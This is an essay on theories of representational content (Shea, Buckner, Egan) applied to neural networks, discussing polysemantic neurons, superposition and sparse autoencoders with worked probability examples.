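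Shea has a better reason to allow several contents when different users rely on different correlations. A male firefly uses a flash to find a receptive female, and a predator uses the same flash to find a small insect to eat. The users can also be systems within one animal. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, a single motor signal drives the worm forward and cancels a reflex that would otherwise resist the movement. To the motor system the signal means "move forward", and to the system that controls the reflex it means that the animal is moving under its own control. The number of contents depends on how many systems use the signal, so we can find that number by studying the worm. R has only one use in the running model, so this kind of pluralism would give it only one content.

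### Looking forward instead of back

All these theories use past selection or learning, which established a behaviour, to fix content. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, doubts that this history can determine content, and uses Dretske's later theory to show why. Dretske held that learning gives an internal state control of a behaviour because of what the state indicates, and that the state so acquires the function of indicating it.

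Dretske first required a perfect correlation during learning, but real learners make mistakes throughout their training, and human experts keep improving for decades, so there was never an error-free period. If a weaker correlation is enough, the learning history leaves too many candidates for a state's content. A state that controls a bird's feeding may have correlated, to differing degrees, with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Each of these also correlated with getting food, and Buckner argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive only to the strength of such correlations. Shea could use his reply to Fodor to exclude the specks, since being dark does not make something nourishing, but "housefly", "fly" and "prey" would remain.

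Buckner therefore takes a representation's content to be whatever property the animal's error-correction learning would systematically make it indicate better in its environment, if learning changed it at all. He has in mind a network that predicts its own next sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and when they fail to appear, it gives more weight to quacking the next time. Nobody has to tell the animal that the decoy isn't a duck, so the theory doesn't presuppose the content it is meant to explain.

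Suppose the animal in the running model can learn in this way and has come to expect the smell of dog when R occurs. The smell is much rarer without a dog, so this prediction fails much more often when a fox has triggered R. As the animal adjusts, R will come to depend on more than the pattern, and foxes will trigger it less. R is therefore becoming a better sign of dogs and a worse sign of the pattern. On Buckner's theory, R already means "dog", so a fox that triggers it now causes an error. The theory handles both the fox and the retina, which no purely probabilistic rule did in this model.

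The theory covers only animals that can correct themselves. Some frogs keep snapping at pellets however often this fails to get them food, and Buckner concludes that their states have at most a simpler kind of content. By contrast, he takes an experiment he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber as evidence that ravens represent being seen, and not just the direction of a rival's eyes. The ravens first learned to steal food by watching through a peephole where an experimenter hid it. Later, when the peephole was open and they could hear a recording of another bird but see none, they hid their own food as they did when a visible rival was watching, even though they had no gaze to respond to.

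Buckner's definition still relies on function, because it refers to error-correction learning that is "properly functioning". We need to tell proper learning from faulty learning, usually by asking what selection favoured. Past selection then helps to settle how the learning mechanism ought to work, but not what each state represents.

### What information still does

Once function has determined that R represents the dog, it is fair to ask, as Artiga and Sebastián did, what information contributes. The pattern correlated more strongly with R but still wasn't its content, and the standard theory assigned the content "danger" to the scrubwren's trill without using probability.

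Stegmann shows that information, understood as probability raising, helps explain why an animal is disposed to run when R occurs. In the past, R raised the probability of a dog, so animals that ran when R occurred survived more often, and the disposition spread. If R had made no difference to the probability of a dog, these animals would have done no better than others, and the disposition would not have spread. We can explain why the animal ran just now without mentioning probability raising, since it ran because R occurred and it is disposed to run when R occurs.

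In the running model, an animal that runs when R occurs runs from 81% of dogs, whereas one that ran equally often but at random would run from about 12%. The same reasoning applies to learning, as with Rescorla's rats.

Information explains how a state could have acquired its function, but it doesn't help to choose among the candidate contents, since R raises the probabilities of all of them. Shea's account gives information a larger part when a system has several stages. *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* describes a visual system in which one state correlates with the colour of a surface and another with motion in a small area. The system combines them to produce a state that correlates with a whole object's direction of motion. The animal got its reward because the object was moving in a certain direction, so neither colour nor local motion helps explain why its behaviour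 became established. They do help explain how the final state comes to correlate with the object's direction. If we relied only on the conditions for success, we could assign a content to the final state but not to the states that produced it.

This is the best answer to the charge that information is idle, but it applies only where there are intermediate states. For R, which leads straight from the eye to running, information does little to fix R's content beyond requiring that R make it more probable. Shea seems to accept a modest role for information. When Gallistel urged him to adopt a stronger measure than probability raising, he replied that the rest of the theory supplies the restrictions.

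### Is content a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the brain's computations are objective, but that the contents we assign to them are a "pragmatic gloss" added for our own explanatory purposes. She argues that Shea's theory is pragmatic too. A brain state stands in many objective causal relations, and she thinks we prefer the unmediated ones only because they give us better explanations.

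Shea answers with the example of a rat that has learned to reach food from a certain place in a maze. One of its brain cells fires there, and the firing correlates with the rat's location, a little black dot on the floor and a certain arrangement of visible landmarks. Setting off in a particular direction led to food because of where the rat was. The dot didn't cause the rat to get food, and that is true whatever anyone's interests are. Shea compares this to the length of a text, which may affect how hard the text is to explain but depends only on the number of words.

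Egan also objects that correlations between brain states and the world already explain an animal's success, so content adds nothing. Shea replies that correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about some outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. We need the history of stabilization to explain that, and on his theory this history is part of what fixes content.

The reply to the first objection is convincing for the black dot and weaker for ALCOVE. Shea preferred "exemplar 1" to "category A" as the content of ALCOVE's middle node because it gives a better understanding of how the network sorts. Both correlations are real, and strengthening either would help equally. Shea could say that the intermediate conditions must match the steps by which the network actually computes, but the node's activity makes category A more probable too, and it is hard to see which causal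 fact rules that content out. He adds that if causal explanation always depends on our interests, then biology is no better off than the theory of content. That is true, but for ALCOVE Egan needs only the claim that two assignments of content can fit the same causes and that we choose the one we find more illuminating.

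## Whether polysemantic neurons and superposed features make the problem worse

The candidate contents of ALCOVE's middle node were at least related, since exemplar 1 has certain visual features and belongs to category A. Larger neural networks contain units that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Many researchers also think that these networks store more properties of their input than they have neurons, so the stored properties interfere with one another. If so, a unit's activity may raise the probability of a state just because of how the network stores those properties.

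### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it to produce the neuron's activation. One common function, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. Most directions in this space run between the axes. To read a vector along a direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by the weight that the direction gives that neuron, then add the results. A network could therefore encode the presence of a dog in one neuron or in a direction that involves hundreds of neurons.

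### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property shared by all three. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated inputs.

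There are many such neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of another image classifier, ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

When 4e:55 fires, it raises the probability of a cat face and of a car front, as R does for a dog and a fox. But a distant fox sets off R because it looks like a dog, so we could say that R represents something dog-like. We can't do the same for 4e:55, because the only description that covers its causes is a disjunction. We can't blame poor viewing conditions either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates Fodor's disjunction problem with a horse that triggers a "dog" state in bad light, but 4e:55 responds to car fronts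 in plain view.

### How common are polysemantic neurons?

Whether polysemantic neurons make the problem worse depends on how "polysemantic" is defined. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if inputs involving either of two distinct concepts activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour in relation to both. Most measurements test only the first condition.

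In an often-quoted result, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or under 2%. This shows that few neurons have a simple description, but a neuron that is hard to describe can still respond only to related things.

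*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each of four concepts. In one dataset, about 38% of these neurons were on all four lists. Some of them may be very active whatever the input.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives another reason to distrust such counts. A neuron that responds to "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans may be detecting just the word, but a standard score treats it as responding to two concepts. In texts containing words with several senses, the scores flagged many neurons as polysemantic, but the two inputs shared a word in about 57% of the input pairs that activated those neurons.

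Two measures of polysemanticity give opposite results for the last layers of ResNet-50. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested whether the 50 image patches that most excite each neuron fall into separate groups with distinct names. They found more polysemanticity in the last group of layers than in the one before. *CoE* (2025), which uses a different score, found the least polysemanticity in the last group and the most in the middle of the network.

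The best evidence about larger networks comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, looking for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained networks. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons. In larger networks the Rosetta neurons also responded more selectively, often to a single concept, while the other neurons remained less selective. So larger networks have more neurons with one clear meaning, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

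### Superposition

A layer with more features to encode than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that networks then spread features across neurons, and called this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in very small networks that had to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list.

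*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron. Feature 1 moves the neuron's activation to +1 and feature 2 moves it to −1, so a positive activation means that feature 1 is present and a negative one means that feature 2 is. This method fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the activation is zero, as it is when neither is present. If the features are independent and each is present 5% of the time, both are present 0.25% of the time, and the reconstruction is then wrong about both. Reserving the neuron for feature 1 and always assuming that feature 2 is absent is wrong 5% of the time. Counting a mistake about either feature as one error, sharing the neuron gives 5 errors per 1,000 occasions and reserving it gives 50. Sharing stops being better once each feature is present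 at least half of the time.

Depending on how rare and how important the features were, the 2022 networks gave some features a dimension of their own, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons. Some neurons were monosemantic and others were polysemantic.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that we can show a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone, but to show superposition we have to identify more features than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the features' directions are not at right angles, and a single procedure can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can form even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature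 its own, because the random starting weights happen to assign two features to one neuron and training leaves them there. Nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large trained network has each cause. There is also evidence that some quantities lie along curves in activation space, so not every feature is a single direction.

### Five features in two dimensions

To see how overlap affects probabilities, suppose that five independent features are each present with probability 0.05. The network stores them in two dimensions as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, and the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the same arrangement to illustrate superposition.

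A detector reads the vector along the direction of feature 1. Each feature that is present changes the reading by the cosine of its angle from feature 1. Feature 1 adds 1, features 2 and 5 are 72 degrees away and add 0.309 each, and features 3 and 4 are 144 degrees away and subtract 0.809 each.

| Features present | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 |

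Suppose the detector fires when the reading is above 0.55. It does so when feature 1 is present without 3 or 4, with probability 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0451. It also fires when both neighbours are present and nothing else is, with probability 0.05² × 0.95³, or 0.0021. The only other case, in which features 1, 2 and 5 occur with one of the remaining two, has a probability of about 0.00001. The detector therefore fires with probability 0.0473, and the posterior probability of feature 1 is 0.0451 / 0.0473, or 0.955.

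The neighbours' probabilities rise too. Feature 2 is present in 5% of the cases with feature 1 (probability 0.0023) and in all of the cases where the two neighbours set off the detector together (0.0021). Its posterior is therefore 0.0044 / 0.0473, or 0.093, up from 0.05.

If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, one neighbour is enough to make the neuron fire. The neuron then fires without feature 1 when at least one neighbour is active and features 3 and 4 are both inactive, which has a probability of 0.95³ × 0.0975, or 0.0836. It fires with feature 1 with a probability of 0.0456, slightly more than before because a neighbour can now offset feature 3 or 4. The total probability of firing is 0.1292, so the posterior is 0.353 for feature 1 and, by the same calculation, 0.351 for each neighbour.

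| State | Posterior, threshold 0.55 | Difference | Ratio | Posterior, threshold 0.25 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.955 | +0.905 | 19.1 | 0.353 | +0.303 | 7.06 |
| Feature 2 (same for 5) | 0.093 | +0.043 | 1.87 | 0.351 | +0.301 | 7.02 |
| At least one of 1, 2 and 5 | 1 | +0.857 | 7.01 | 1 | +0.857 | 7.01 |
| Feature 3 (same for 4) | 0.0001 | −0.050 | 0.003 | 0.002 | −0.048 | 0.04 |

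At the lower threshold, the disjunction of all three features scores highest on the difference measure by a wide margin. The detector can't fire unless at least one of them is present, so the disjunction's probability rises from 0.143 to 1. Disjunctions tend not to score highest on the ratio measure, because it averages over their members. Feature 1 still scores highest there, but only narrowly, with 7.06 against 7.02 for each neighbour and 7.01 for the disjunction. The disjunction scores slightly below its members because firing is nearly certain when two of them are present at once, and the disjunction counts those occasions only once.

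With five dimensions, the network could put the five directions at right angles. A reading along feature 1's direction would then depend only on feature 1. The detector would fire exactly when feature 1 was present, and its firing would leave the probabilities of the other four features at 0.05.

In two dimensions, a higher threshold can stop the detector from changing the probabilities of the neighbouring features. If the detector fires only above 0.9, it fires only when feature 1 is present and features 3 and 4 are absent. The posterior of feature 1 is then 1, and the probability of each neighbour stays at exactly 0.05. But the detector misses feature 1 on nearly 10% of the occasions when it is present. Firing also raises the probability that feature 3 is absent from 0.95 to 1, so the detector still carries information about a feature unrelated to feature 1.

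### What overlap adds to the problem

The side effects discussed earlier reflected facts about the world. For example, R raises the probability of a smell of dog because dogs smell. Features 1 and 2 in the pentagon have no such connection in the world. The detector raises the probability of feature 2 only because the network stored the two features close together.

Shea's requirement of a common natural reason doesn't exclude this. Feature 2 raises the reading every time it occurs because of the network's weights, so the connection is regular and has an explanation. But it is accidental that feature 2, rather than feature 3 or 4, is next to feature 1. Another training run might have arranged the pentagon differently. Dravid and colleagues explain the scarcity of Rosetta neurons similarly, supposing that neurons which mix many features do so differently in each network. Two networks could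 then perform equally well on the same data even though their detectors for the same feature made different unrelated states more probable.

Overlap also makes the result of a maximal-raising rule less stable. Suppose that feature 1 becomes twice as common, with a probability of 0.10, and nothing else changes. With the threshold at 0.25, the detector still fires on 91.18% of the occasions when feature 1 is present, but it now fires on 91.20% of those when feature 2 is present, because feature 1 is more often present too and contributes to the firing. The ratio measure therefore ranks both neighbours above feature 1, even though the detector reads feature 1's direction. It seems implausible that a detector could stop representing a feature because the feature had become more common.

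The pentagon exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Math for AI safety* explains, so a wide layer can store many features with little overlap between any two. It can't avoid overlap entirely. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap, which is about 0.032 for a million features in 1,000 dimensions. If no overlap were larger than this, at least 16 other features would have to be present together to push a reading above 0.5 without feature 1. Each unrelated feature would therefore gain very little probability, although a great many could gain some. This matters for the claim that every state raises the probabilities of countless others, but it should rarely change which state comes first.

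Network size may cause a further problem for anyone who infers content from measured correlations. Landau and Keren discuss a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks have more chance correlations between their activations and any given property. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the similarity that others had reported between different networks' representations disappeared. Chance correlations belong to the sample and not to the underlying probabilities, so they don't add contents under the definitions of information used here, but they make it harder to find out which states a unit makes more probable.

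### The neuron may be the wrong vehicle

All this assumes that the vehicle that carries the content is a single neuron or a detector that either fires or doesn't. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as being a curve. Separating vehicle from content lets us ask whether neuron 4e:55 has strange content or is just a poor choice of vehicle.

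Shi and colleagues describe a case where the problem comes entirely from the choice of vehicle. Two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Feature 1 sets neurons A and B both to 0.71, while feature 2 sets A to −0.71 and B to 0.71. If each feature is again present 5% of the time, then given only that B is above 0.5, each has a posterior of 0.513. The ratio is 10.3 for each feature and for their disjunction, so the three tie on the ratio measure. The difference measure is highest for the disjunction.

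The two features do not overlap, however. Adding the activations of A and B and dividing by the square root of 2 gives 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent, regardless of feature 2. The direction halfway between A and B therefore represents only feature 1, even though neuron B is polysemantic. For this reason, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemantic neurons as an unsurprising consequence of linear algebra, in which one set of axes is as good as another. It adds that functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, somewhat encourage features to line up with neurons.

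The same approach works well for the pentagon, even though its directions overlap. Suppose one neuron's axis lies along feature 1 and a second neuron's axis is at right angles to it. If only the first neuron is available and its activation is 0.309, either feature 2 or feature 5 is present. The second neuron's activation distinguishes them, because it is 0.951 for feature 2 and −0.951 for feature 5. Together, the two activations distinguish all 32 combinations of present and absent features, with one exception. The vector is zero both when no feature is present and when all five are, because their directions cancel out. All five are present about three times in ten million occasions.

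So the uncertainty about features 1, 2 and 5 came from the detector, which discards the second neuron's activation and records only whether the first is above a threshold. For anyone who can read the whole vector precisely, superposition adds almost nothing to the list of states whose probability is raised. But the vectors for feature 1 alone and for features 2 and 5 together are only 0.38 apart, so moderate noise could make it hard to distinguish them.

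The whole vector is a less satisfactory vehicle for representation. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the vector makes it certain that they are present and that the other three are absent. If the vector has one content, that content is the entire combination. But the network might need to act on feature 1 whatever else is present, and for that, something in it must respond to feature 1 in particular. Eliasmith's theory takes this into account by making content depend both on what a neural state statistically depends on and on the decoders, the ways in which later stages read the neural code. On this theory, a direction in the pentagon is a vehicle only if some later stage of the network reads along it.

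This gives a reason to prefer some vehicles to others, and it doesn't always count against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons affect a language model's output and found that about 100 were enough to control how the model made verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the separate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Tigges and colleagues, reports similar evidence of sparse computation in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A few neurons can be enough to control a model's output in some tasks, so we shouldn't assume that the right vehicle is always a direction spread across a whole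 layer. But these results don't show that each of those neurons has a single content.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of the body. Williams and colleagues think we should judge a division by how well it helps us explain, predict and control what the network does. This is sensible advice for research, but it is awkward for a theory of content, because if the division depends on our aims, whether a network has made a mistake might depend on them too. Eliasmith's appeal to decoders offers a way out, because the network's weights determine which directions the later layers read along.

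### One disjunctive content, several contents, or an error

Suppose that 4e:55 fires at the front of a car. There are at least three ways to describe what has happened.

- The neuron has one disjunctive content, "cat face, car front or cat's legs", which is true.
- The neuron has several contents and on this occasion carries "car front", which is also true.
- The neuron means "cat face" and has made an error.

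Raising probabilities is compatible with all three. Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* distinguished the first two before anyone applied the distinction to artificial networks. Two or more ordinary properties can each have a lawful connection to a single symbol without making the symbol disjunctive. Conversely, one property can have a lawful connection to several symbols. Mariano concludes that there are two disjunction problems. Both kinds of connection occur in artificial networks, where some neurons respond to several features and some features involve several neurons.

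To tell the three descriptions apart, we need to know what the rest of the network does with the neuron's activation. Suppose a self-driving car contains a neuron that fires for pedestrians and for parked cars, and its only effect is to apply the brakes. Nothing in the system treats the two cases differently, so "pedestrian or parked car" is a reasonable content, and the neuron's firing is correct in both cases. InceptionV1, by contrast, has to tell cats from cars. If later layers combine 4e:55 with some neurons to recognise cats and with others to recognise cars, the network never uses the disjunction. It is then better to say that the neuron is part of two vehicles, one for cats and one for cars, much as a letter is part of many words. But if later layers always count its firing in favour of "cat", and the network misclassifies cars as a result, the firing is an error.

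Interventions can test these descriptions. If we silence the neuron on images of cars and the network recognises cars less well, then the neuron's response to cars is useful, not an error. If the network recognises them better, the response probably is an error. To decide between one disjunctive content and several contents, we can hold the neuron's activation fixed and vary the rest of the layer, to see whether the network's output distinguishes cats from cars. Gupta and Kumar pasted patches from one of a neuron's groups of preferred images into other images, and the neuron's activation rose more than it did for control patches. This confirms that each group of images excites the neuron, but it doesn't show how the network uses the activation.

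The five-feature detector shows why we need to know how a detector is used. The table gives its mistakes per 1,000 occasions (misses plus false alarms) if it has to find feature 1, and if it has to find any of features 1, 2 and 5.

| Task | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Find feature 1 | 7 | 88 |
| Find any of features 1, 2 and 5 | 95 | 13 |

With the lower threshold, the detector fires 129 times per 1,000 occasions. If a network uses it to find feature 1, 84 of those firings are errors, but if a network uses it to find the group, none are. The probabilities are the same in both networks, so no purely probabilistic rule can give the two detectors different contents, just as none could distinguish the predator's insects from the metamers.

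The strength of a neuron's activation can sometimes distinguish features that share the neuron, as the rest of the layer can. Feature 1 alone produces a reading of 1 and a single neighbour produces 0.31, so a later layer could respond differently to high and moderate readings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that neuron 480 in GPT-2 was among the most active for every class of input in the dataset, but that its typical activations for different classes were partly separate. If later layers use this difference, the vehicles for neuron 480 are ranges of activation. Neuron 675 was also among the most active for every class but showed no such separation, so a later layer would have to rely on other neurons to tell the classes apart.

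*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups with different meanings, describes each group separately, and revises the descriptions by checking how well they predict the neuron's activation. These descriptions predict activations much better than a single description does, which is some evidence that the neuron responds to several distinct things. But they would predict activations equally well whether the neuron had one disjunctive content or several contents, because the two differ only in what happens after the neuron fires.

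Even after we sort a neuron's responses into groups, the older problems also remain within each group. *Use and usability* (2026) considers a neuron that responds to edges. We could say that it represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of a texture. Unlike cats and cars, these candidates are connected with one another, and a single stimulus often satisfies more than one of them. Even if every neuron responded to only one kind of thing, we would still have to say whether the neuron for cat faces represented cat faces, things that look like cat faces, or a certain arrangement of light and dark in the image.

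## Whether sparse autoencoders find units with determinate content

If a network stores features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, those neurons may not have clear contents. Researchers don't know in advance which directions matter, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, h:

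h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

A decoder then tries to rebuild x from h:

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights (W) and constants (b). Each number in h belongs to one entry in a "dictionary", and each entry has a direction in activation space. To rebuild x, the decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results to the constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in h).

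The squared error penalises bad reconstructions, and the sum penalises using many entries or large numbers. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions.

Under superposition, the layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons. If only a few features are present at a time, a short sum should be enough to rebuild the vector. Suppose the dictionary has an entry for each of the five features that share two dimensions. When only feature 2 is present, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly from entry 2, with a penalty of λ, or from entries 1 and 3, with a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours entry 2, which matches the feature that is present.

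Expecting each entry to have one meaning was a further step, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the monosemanticity assumption. On this assumption, the entries stand for things a person can interpret one at a time. The training objective has no term for meaning, and *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it only weakly encourages entries with a single concept.

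### From 512 neurons to 34 million entries

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026).

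A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the results in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. One entry responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that entry, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

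Only just over half of London's 32 boroughs had an entry. The model may still have had concepts of the rest, since Cirillo and colleagues note that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain any particular concept. The reconstructions also lose information that the model uses. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

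Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that handle images and text, and Anthropic called it a valuable tool in its *Circuits Updates* (2026). But *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) found that the entries isolate features incompletely and don't reliably have one meaning.

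### False alarms and misses

An entry can be active when its supposed concept is absent. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate entry. The entry's content could be broader than its label, or the entry could sometimes be wrong, and we can't tell which from the label.

Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions would produce some false alarms. When features 2 and 5 are both present in the five-feature example, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the vector for feature 1. The penalty for rebuilding this sum from entries 2 and 5 is 2λ, but the penalty for rebuilding it from entry 1 is only 0.62λ. The penalty therefore favours using entry 1, which wrongly indicates that feature 1 is weakly present.

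Suppose the autoencoder always finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest penalty, and each feature is again present 5% of the time. Over all combinations of features, feature 1 is absent 4.5% of the time when entry 1 is active, and entry 1 is inactive 9.3% of the time when feature 1 is present. These errors should be rarer in a wide layer, where directions overlap less. But they are the autoencoder's errors, and there may be no error in the network itself if a later layer reads the vector differently.

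### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad entry is often replaced by several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this "feature splitting" as the case in which the narrow entries together activate on roughly the same inputs as the broad one, with almost no overlap between them. An entry for dogs might split into entries for spaniels, terriers and so on. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of entries depends on the experimenters' choices, and that experimenters have no principled way to decide between the results.

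This is a new form of the dog-in-full-view problem. By the ratio measure, R meant "dog in full view" rather than "dog" once we listed the narrower state. Here, the size of the dictionary determines whether the narrower states are listed.

Absorption is harder to spot, because a broad entry survives but stops responding to some of its cases. Suppose a network stores "dog" and "spaniel" as two unit-length directions at right angles, so that a spaniel produces the sum of both. If the autoencoder has one entry for each direction, a spaniel adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. If the spaniel entry instead points halfway between the two, it can rebuild the vector for a spaniel by itself. This adds only 1.41λ, and the dog entry stays inactive.

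If a dog is present 10% of the time and a fifth of dogs are spaniels, the dog entry is now active exactly when a dog of another breed is present, which is 8% of the time.

| Candidate content of the "dog" entry | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Dog other than a spaniel | 0.08 | 1 | 0.92 | 12.5 |

By both measures, a maximal-raising rule assigns the entry the content "dog other than a spaniel". The exclusion of spaniels comes from the penalty, since the network still stores every dog along the same direction. A later layer that reads that direction gets the same value for a spaniel as for a terrier.

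Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption in real language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. Entries that seemed to detect a particular first letter failed to respond to some words that began with it. For those words, a more specific entry was active instead, and its direction included information about the letter. Changing the dictionary size or the penalty strength wasn't enough to solve the problem.

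### Whether two dictionaries agree

If a dictionary listed the contents that a network actually has, we would expect a second dictionary for the same layer to list much the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each, trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can work well without another reproducing its entries.

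Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Two dictionaries could divide dogs into breeds differently while agreeing about which part of activation space concerns dogs. But the network is the same, so its contents can't depend on which dictionary we trained. At most, the entries that recur across dictionaries are candidates for units with determinate content.

There is some evidence that more stable units are also easier to interpret. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks (2026)* compared 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, and found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the stability of units, which concerns how well we can tell them apart, and whether they had a consistent meaning. The correlation is strong but leaves plenty of room for exceptions, and the paper treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for a single meaning.

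*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so on a theory like Shea's their states have no function and represent nothing. Those states still carry information about the input, and an autoencoder can sort that information into groups we recognise.

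### Several descriptions for one unit

Most automated methods describe a unit by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a summary. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (NeurIPS 2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues argue that this creates an illusion of monosemanticity because it allows only one concept per unit. PRISM samples texts from different parts of the activation range, clusters the sentences and has a language model label each cluster. It then converts the labels to vectors to measure their similarity, and counts a unit as polysemantic if its labels are very different.

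PRISM's best descriptions were more accurate than those of an earlier single-description method. Neurons often encoded several distinct concepts, whereas entries from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, were highly monosemantic in every layer. This is good evidence that autoencoders separate unrelated things, such as cats and cars, but weaker evidence that they separate related ones. The labels "dogs" and "dogs and foxes" are very similar, yet responding to a fox is an error only under the first.

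*Rethinking SAE Evaluation (2026)* tests explanations against texts that played no part in producing them. A judge uses the explanation to predict how active the unit will be, and the explanation's "lift" is

(average score with the explanation) − (average score with an uninformative guess).

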